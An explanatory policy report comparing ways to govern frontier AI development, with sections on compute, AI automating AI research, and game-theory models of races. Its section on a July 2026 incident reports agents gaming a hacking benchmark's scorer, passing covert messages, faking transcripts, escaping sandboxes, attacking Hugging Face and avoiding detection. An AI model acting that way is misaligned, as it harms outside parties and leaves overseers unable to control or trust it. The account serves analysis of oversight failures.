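# Options for governing frontier AI development: multilateral control, a single project, or a halt

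## Frontier AI, its inputs and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. As of late 2026, a few companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States. These companies are working towards AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is the field's name for a further stage, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. States could respond by setting common rules for many developers, by concentrating development in a single project, or by halting it beyond a fixed limit. The case for each option depends on the harm these systems could do and on what it takes to build them, since a state can restrict only what it can find.

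### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Development starts with pretraining, in which the network processes huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly predicts the next fragment, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. This gives the model broad knowledge but little tendency to do useful work.

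Further training gives the model that inclination. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance. If a shortcut scores as well as an honest solution, training strengthens the shortcut, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

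Companies usually use a finished model internally before customers see it. Staff test it and run it as an agent, a program that plans, runs commands and works on a task for hours with little supervision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. To release a model externally, a company can sell access to it on its own servers, where the company can watch for abuse and cut users off, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. A rule that applies only at release therefore doesn't cover internal use or models that are never released. It would not have covered the July 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model played the main part.

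### Chips and data centres

Frontier AI developers need specialised chips, data centres to house them, good algorithms and skilled people. Chips are the easiest of these for governments to control because they are physical objects that a few factories make in countable numbers. Algorithms are harder to control because they spread through published papers and employees who change jobs.

A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of these chips. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory beside each processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that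 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Large data centres are hard to hide. In mid-2026 the largest that Epoch AI knew of, a site at New Carlisle shared by Amazon and Anthropic, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit of comparison. It had cost about $35 billion and had a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that states can see one another's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

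Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. The capacity of the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count. At that pace it grows more than tenfold in two years, so a legal limit on the size of a site would soon have a very different effect from the one its drafters intended. Nvidia is no longer the only important supplier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's figure and enough to fill New Carlisle almost three times.

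Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to control AI, because better algorithms get more capability from the same hardware, so the amount of computing that a dangerous system requires falls over time. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware explains part of that fall.

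### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it has begun. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower development, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building its successors.

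OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, there had been less agent labour than human labour. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

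A sequel in November under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured what the agents can do alone. They completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Some of OpenAI's heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day on agents.

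Agents do not yet run AI development on their own. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Hours of agent labour also overstate the gain in speed, because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. If agents did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. A shortage of computing power for experiments also slows progress.

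Even partial automation of AI research matters for governance. A company can use its best unreleased model to build the next one, so its advantage can grow out of public view. A data centre full of research agents also speeds up development without training any model itself, so limiting only training runs would leave this work unrestricted.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent must break into software and bring back a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access, and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some had no solution.

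The sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents discovered that they could leave one another messages on it. They began doing so in May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity late that month, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. On 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym created a new message board by writing messages into directory names.

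Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, roughly 1,200 used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff members wrote the report with one from Redwood Research. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce one for any problem. They then spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found its flag by the intended route. METR concluded that the break-in was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked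 so that the agents could fool it.

The agents behind this were elaborately organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that risked their own scores because the results would help the group. Agents also devised a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found small-scale tampering of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

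On 10 July an OpenAI agent gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents exploited two previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and took full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July.

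The damage was modest. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, by the company's later account, reported in Fortune (2026). The clean-up was more extensive than the theft. Engineers struggled to tell malicious code from harmless leftovers of the test and rebuilt around a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

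Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and investigators found none that did.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. It also blamed its own failure to use certain precautions. It had not run monitors that read the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure also fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that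 surround OpenAI's public product. If so, the company left out precautions that work. The evidence for the monitors is weaker than it seems, though, because OpenAI had by then tuned them with hindsight to this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The outside inquiry was also limited. Investigators had six days on the premises, OpenAI set the scope and had the right to make redactions, and there was so much material that the investigators relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read it.

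Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last. These are forecasts, but the incident itself was already serious. Agents that no human had directed escaped their confinement, coordinated, and attacked an outside company, and their developer failed to notice. Their goal was a test score, but a system with larger aims would also need access, credentials and concealment.

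### Four dangers and the cost of delay

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. At the extreme, AI disempowers or kills humanity. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, because developers do not understand how their systems work and lack robust means to steer them. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, goes further, arguing that people lose control by definition once models are more capable than their designers. That claim is too strong, since weaker parties sometimes constrain stronger ones through institutions and divided powers. The current disagreement is over whether methods for aligning and monitoring AI can keep up with its capabilities. The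 Hugging Face attack is evidence that they had not kept up at one leading company in mid-2026.

Misuse requires only a person or group with harmful aims and access to a capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model that the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Biological weapons are the other main worry. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic has described attempts by users to enlist its model Claude in research that could help build them. The danger of misuse grows as more people gain access, and publishing a model's weights gives everyone access.

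AI could lead to war even if every system obeyed its owner. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres, or to attack before the rival gains that advantage, and the rival has a reason to retaliate.

The remaining danger, concentration of power, is greatest if AI systems stay under human control. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose AI did that work would need far fewer of them. Barnett and Scher class this danger under "lock-in" and give the example of a stable worldwide authoritarian regime. Keeping powerful models in few hands limits misuse by criminals, but it makes this danger worse by giving the holders more power.

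Delayed or lost benefits weigh against all four. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes about a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if Amodei is even partly right, a year's delay would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Delay would also hold back protective uses of AI. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher, who favour an eventual halt, count slower benefits among its drawbacks. They also think a halt might have to last for decades, in which case many people now alive would never see those benefits.

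## How the three options differ

The options differ in how many projects may advance the frontier, how far they may go, and who decides. A project is any organisation that builds frontier models, whether a company, a government laboratory or a consortium of states. Governments could also take three other courses without agreeing on anything, and those differ in the same ways.

| Course | Projects at the frontier | How far they may go | Who decides |
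|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral control | Many | As far as each meets the common conditions | Several states together |
| Single project | One, with everyone else behind it | As far as its governors choose | The project's governors |
| Halt | None beyond the line | To a fixed line, until stated conditions hold | The states that agree on the line |
| Light regulation | Many | No common limit | Companies, under each government's own rules |
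| National race for dominance | At least one per racing state | No limit | Each racing government |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | As many as rivals tolerate | To the point where a rival would attack | Every state able to carry out the threat |

A halt can stop development at today's frontier or well beyond it. In late 2025 some 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely (quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). Under that wording, companies could keep improving their models until they came close to superintelligence, and somebody would have to judge when that was. A halt leaves most other uses of AI alone. In its *Summary* (April 2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects narrow AI for biology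 and medicine to remain available during a long moratorium.

### What follows from the definitions

Multilateral control and a halt are easy to confuse because both involve conditions. Under multilateral control, the conditions apply to each developer separately, so a company that passes the required tests may train its next model while a competitor that fails has to wait. The conditions for ending a halt concern the state of the science or of public opinion, and no company can satisfy them alone. Tests that no developer could yet pass would have the same effect as a halt, but only until one passed.

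A worldwide single project includes a halt for everyone else. To keep the project alone at the frontier, its backers have to track chips, find undeclared data centres and detect secret training runs, as states would have to do to enforce a halt on everyone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly treats one set of restrictions on AI, such as following where key researchers work in case they join a secret project, as the common basis of plans as different as a moratorium on chip production, a twenty-year treaty against superintelligence, and deterrence by sabotage. The burden of checking outsiders is therefore a weak reason to prefer a worldwide single project to a halt. Multilateral control may need more checking in one respect, because inspectors have to judge what happens inside the permitted projects as well as look for hidden ones.

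The number of projects is also independent of the number of regulators. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether AI needs one central international organisation. They found that a central body would have advantages in efficiency and political power, but that it could be slow and brittle, and states might be hard to persuade to join if its rules were stringent. These findings concern the regulator rather than the number of projects. If one world agency licensed ten companies, that would still be multilateral control. A single laboratory could answer to one president or to fifty member states, and the danger of concentrated power depends heavily on which.

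### Courses that need no agreement

Light regulation means that each government makes its own rules and leaves most decisions to the companies. MIRI considered this close to the situation in April 2026. The United States has since added some oversight through an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary process that lets the government examine certain models for 30 days before release. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the order applies to models with strong hacking abilities, as measured by a classified benchmark, and lets the administration define which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes that the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for developers in early August but declined to publish it. No other country takes part in this process, and a review before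 release doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

In a national race for dominance, governments push their own developers to build the most advanced AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces this idea in American politics. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper warns of three risks to a state that races: war, loss of control over the AI, and being overtaken by a rival. A race could end in a single project, but only if the winner then managed to stop everyone else.

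*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes deterrence as a standoff in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Unlike a race, this limits how far projects go, but the limit depends on how much rivals will tolerate, which states may misjudge. Barnett and Scher think states might have to coordinate so much to see one another's projects clearly that the arrangement would come to resemble a negotiated one.

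### Hard cases

A fixed compute cap, which forbids any training run larger than today's largest, is a form of multilateral control that slows AI development without halting it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a rule of this kind and points out that progress would continue because developers would still find better data and better algorithms. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cited estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer training at the cap could, after two years, build a model that would take ten times the cap today, and after four years one that would take a hundred times the cap. To turn the cap into a halt, states would have to lower it as fast as algorithms improved, or restrict research on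 algorithms too. Finke instead envisions a cap that rises in steps as the signatories become satisfied that raising it is safe.

Suppose the United States and China set up a joint laboratory and ban frontier development everywhere else. This plan is a single project, even though two governments share control, because only one project may advance. If each country instead kept its own developers and let the other inspect them, the plan would be multilateral control with two members. A joint laboratory without the ban would not count as a single project either. Ho and colleagues, for example, discuss a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. They describe nothing that would stop private companies from overtaking it, so it would be one more project among many.

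A waiting period is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it inside the company for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Such a rule is pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development without stopping it. It sets no limit on how far a project may go. The wait would be light regulation if one country adopted it alone, and part of multilateral control if several states adopted it and checked one another's compliance.

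Researchers would keep working during a 90-day wait before they could use a new model, but with a slightly weaker AI assistant. A leading laboratory's frontier releases in 2026 have come a median of 49 days apart, according to a count cited by R&D World. If new models become ready internally at about that rate, the wait would leave researchers using a model one or two releases old. This is also why *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds modest delays using a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

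Other rules that people call pacing come closer to a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stopgap ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. This would be a halt for American companies but not for the world, since developers elsewhere could continue. The group thinks those developers would progress more slowly, however, with fewer advanced American models to copy or steal.

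Nationalisation without a treaty raises the same problem of scale. If Washington merged the American companies into one government laboratory, the world would still have several projects. By the three questions, this is a national race with the government running the American side. Barnett and Scher call it the US National Project and describe how it might become the only project in the world. The laboratory would build superintelligence first and keep control of it, giving the government enough of an advantage to shut down every competing effort. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for this, since satellites could easily spot the facility and missiles could reach it. Their objection applies with much less force to a single project that the main rivals have agreed on and help to govern. Proposals for "a Manhattan Project for AI" often leave open whether the project would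 be national or shared with rivals, which matters more than whether its staff work for a company or a ministry.

The Genesis Mission is a public research programme alongside light regulation, but it can be confused with a single national project because the executive order behind it compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order, which President Trump signed in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research with AI, with private AI companies as partners. It does not restrict who may develop frontier AI. The mission could supply some of the equipment for a national project, but the government would first have to decide that other American developers must stop or join.

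### Published classifications

Other researchers have divided the possibilities differently. Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios and rate each on the four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

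The two researchers use "Off Switch" to mean the capacity to stop frontier development, which they want states to build before deciding whether to use it. The ratings are their judgements and are not directly comparable. The low figures for a halt seem to be for a halt that holds, with "difficult to implement" listed separately as a drawback, while the high figures for a national project include the ways it could fail. The list also omits two of the possibilities that matter most here. It has no scenario in which several states jointly regulate developers that carry on, and it includes an international single project only as something that might follow a halt, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A reader who saw only these four scenarios could easily favour a halt, because each of the other three involves a race, very little control or the threat of attack.

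Hendrycks and colleagues criticise three strategies before presenting their own. They reject a hands-off approach because it would let terrorists and hostile states obtain dangerous models. They consider a moratorium implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. They reject a monopoly because rivals would attack it. The moratorium they discuss is voluntary, so much of their criticism does not apply to a halt that inspectors could verify and states would enforce, though the point about armed forces still does. They also mention an international monopoly, a "CERN for AI", and compare it to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. They set it aside because policymakers have shown less interest in it, which is not a reason to think it a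 worse option. Common rules for many developers are not among the three strategies, although the paper's own programme includes some international cooperation to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

In 2023, when the debate was mostly about which organisations to found, Ho and colleagues proposed four: a commission to establish scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access, and a safety project to pool researchers and compute. The governance organisation comes closest to multilateral control, but states could found all four at once, and most would be useful under any of the three options. The scheme is therefore a poor guide to choosing between the options, as it barely addresses how many projects may advance or where they must stop. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that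 sorts 49 proposals into seven models, has the same limitation. One of its models, the enforcement of "standards or restrictions", covers both multilateral control and a halt.

Two other schemes come closer to the three options. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime, and an "International Monopoly", and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. Their scheme includes a single worldwide project but no halt. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, include a halt, which they call a Global Moratorium, alongside Cooperative Development and Strategic Advantage. They judge the moratorium the hardest to achieve and the pursuit of strategic advantage inherently the riskiest. Their other two categories depend on whether states cooperate or compete, so they do not distinguish a joint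 laboratory from common rules for many companies. That distinction matters for the concentration of power because a joint laboratory would have no competitor to check it.

### Criteria of comparison

Barnett and Scher use the four dangers as their main criteria. Each option must be judged on each danger separately, because a measure that reduces one can increase another. The options should be compared with what would otherwise happen, which at present is light regulation and some racing, so an option that leaves a serious risk of war may still be an improvement.

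The benefits lost to a limit on AI development depend on where the limit is set and how long it lasts. In its first year, a ban on superintelligence that left today's models in use would prevent far fewer benefits than a ban on training any new models.

Feasibility and political requirements are separate criteria, although critics often conflate them. Feasibility is whether an option would work if the necessary parties wanted it, for example whether inspectors could find the chips or a single laboratory could keep its secrets. The political requirements are who would have to agree and what they would have to give up. Hendrycks and colleagues object that no mechanisms exist to verify a moratorium, which is a feasibility problem that engineers might solve. Their other objection, that armed forces want the forbidden capabilities, is political, so better inspection equipment would not remove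 it.

The options differ in how easily the world could reverse them if they turned out to be mistakes. States can in principle end a halt by deciding to, whereas nobody may be able to undo the dominance of a single project that has already built superintelligence. But even a halt could be hard to end well. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies under what conditions the whole treaty would lapse. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. A halt on AI would need terms for both kinds of exit, since its supporters expect most of the benefits of advanced AI to come after it ends.

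## Why states race and when they would stop

Under any of the three options, at least one state gives up its chance to build the most advanced AI first. Many people expect states to refuse, because they think the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over every other, and that if one state holds back, its rival will get there first. Two rivals would then both race, even if each would prefer that neither did. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for the United States to race, predicting that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't".

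### The decisive advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for the premise about advantage to hold. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep pace or attack the leader's data centres before its advantage became decisive. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. The usual suggestions are that superintelligence could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design an impenetrable missile defence.

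The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that brilliant designs must still be procured and produced. Others expect any advantage to be short-lived because spies would steal it.

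Nobody can settle today whether frontier AI would give one state a decisive advantage, and states may act on the fear alone. A government that puts the chance at one in five may still think it too high to risk letting a rival get there first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to reduce this fear by signalling that it would not use its advantage against a rival's sovereignty. But the leader could break its word once nobody was able to punish it.

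### Is China racing, and how far behind is it?

American restraint lets China win only if China is trying to build superintelligence and is close enough to succeed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is trying. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls at the level of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may start racing if that story becomes widely believed.

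Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The roadmap is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but it is still relevant because America's frontier developers are also companies.

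Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. China is further behind in compute. A 2025 Epoch AI survey found that the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputing power the survey could identify and China had 15%, though it covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. By the end of that year, the five largest American owners held at least 71% of the world's AI computing power, leaving the rest to China and everyone else.

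Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. Model comparisons usually cover only released models, so they miss any that American companies keep for internal use. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which helps them match existing models much more than surpass them. Chip counts depend on whether analysts include smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Model comparisons measure how long China took to catch up with an earlier system, so the compute gap may be a better guide to the next few years, especially if AI research comes to depend on running huge numbers of agents. For now, a lead of about seven months would allow the United States only a short slowdown on its own.

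### A worked example

If China is racing, or might, whether both states race depends on how they value the possible outcomes. Suppose two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. For illustration, say that winning is worth 100 to a state, losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth −50, a catastrophe that ruins both is worth −1000, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let p be the risk of catastrophe when one state races and q the risk when both do. We can assume q is higher, since competitors take less care over safety.

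The average payoffs are then:

- for a state that races alone, 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p
- for a state that holds back while the other races, −50(1 − p) − 1000p, or −50 − 950p
- for each state when both race, 25(1 − q) − 1000q, or 25 − 1025q

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 | −97.5 | −77.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
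| 15% | 20% | −65 | −192.5 | −180 | Do the same as the rival |
| 15% | 25% | −65 | −192.5 | −231.25 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| 5% | 15% | 45 | −97.5 | −128.75 | Do the opposite of the rival |

With risks of 5% and 10%, the race argument holds. A state gains 45 by racing against a rival that holds back, and racing also limits its losses if the rival races. Both therefore race and each ends up with −77.5, when each could have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither state can rely on the other's promise to stop unless something punishes the state that breaks it.

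Risks of 15% and 20% produce an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each state stops if it trusts the other to stop, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. If a second racer adds ten percentage points of risk instead of five, holding back is best even against a rival that races. The last row is a game of chicken, in which each state wants to be the only racer.

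Mutual restraint becomes stable when racing alone is worth less than the 0 that a state gets by keeping to the agreement. That means 100 − 1100p < 0, so p must be greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. The payoff for losing does not appear in this condition because a state whose rival is holding back cannot lose the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, makes the same point with a nearly identical model, in which only the ratio of the harm from catastrophe to the benefit of winning matters. The risk threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. One commenter objected that the benefit of winning could look enormous to an individual leader, who might hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them.

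Fear of losing does affect how much trust a state needs. With the earlier risks of 15% and 20%, a state loses 65 by racing if the rival turns out to be holding back, and 12.5 by holding back if the rival turns out to be racing. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the probability that the rival is holding back is above 12.5/77.5, or about 16%. With risks of 10% and 15%, only just past the threshold, it would need to be 62% sure that the rival is holding back.

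If the risk q is below about 2.4%, the states face no dilemma. Both prefer a race to mutual restraint, because winning gains them more than losing costs them. Someone who thinks the risk is that low has no reason to want a treaty on these grounds.

A catastrophe that both sides would suffer is also a weak deterrent once the rival is already racing. If joining adds no risk (q = p), the state gains 75(1 − p) by joining, however terrible the catastrophe, because it faces the same danger either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same result in a model where rivals choose when to deploy AGI, and concludes that even smaller disasters beforehand would not stop them. The result depends on the second racer adding no danger. Where it does add some, as in the example, states have a reason to stay out. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe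 deployment and sharing the winner's gains, which narrows the gap between winning and losing.

### What more detailed models add

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when teams do not care who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

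More teams usually means more danger. With μ at 2 and full enmity, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's run no risk of disaster, while five such teams run a 60% risk. For two teams, the risk rises to 33% if each knows its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay in front, taking precautions only in proportion to its lead. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger by making it more likely that a strong team wins without gambling.

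*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and drastically reduce safety only when they learn they are close. Public information is therefore less risky than private information, except where a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The United States and China are fairly close in models but far apart in compute, so it is hard to say whether learning each other's position would lead them to compete less or to reduce safety. Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by reporting whether each side was complying without revealing how far it had got.

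*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so each chooses only between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. The slower country still arrives first with probability x, and acceleration by either country costs both of them c. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c, and in an assurance game otherwise. Because the shared cost in this model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, holding back is never the best response to a rival that accelerates.

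The three researchers then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI gets closer, those benefits matter less relative to the prize. An agreement would thus be easiest to sustain if states made it early, and would come under the most strain shortly before AGI arrives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, which could have the opposite effect and create conditions for cooperation.

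States can also make restraint more valuable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If such sharing raised the value of mutual restraint from 0 to 20 in the worked example, the threshold would fall from 9.1% to 7.3%. Whether this can prevent a race depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

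Roussel and colleagues ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. They base the 15% on their reading of surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is C. If C is low, both states race, and if it is high, both pause. In between, either they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

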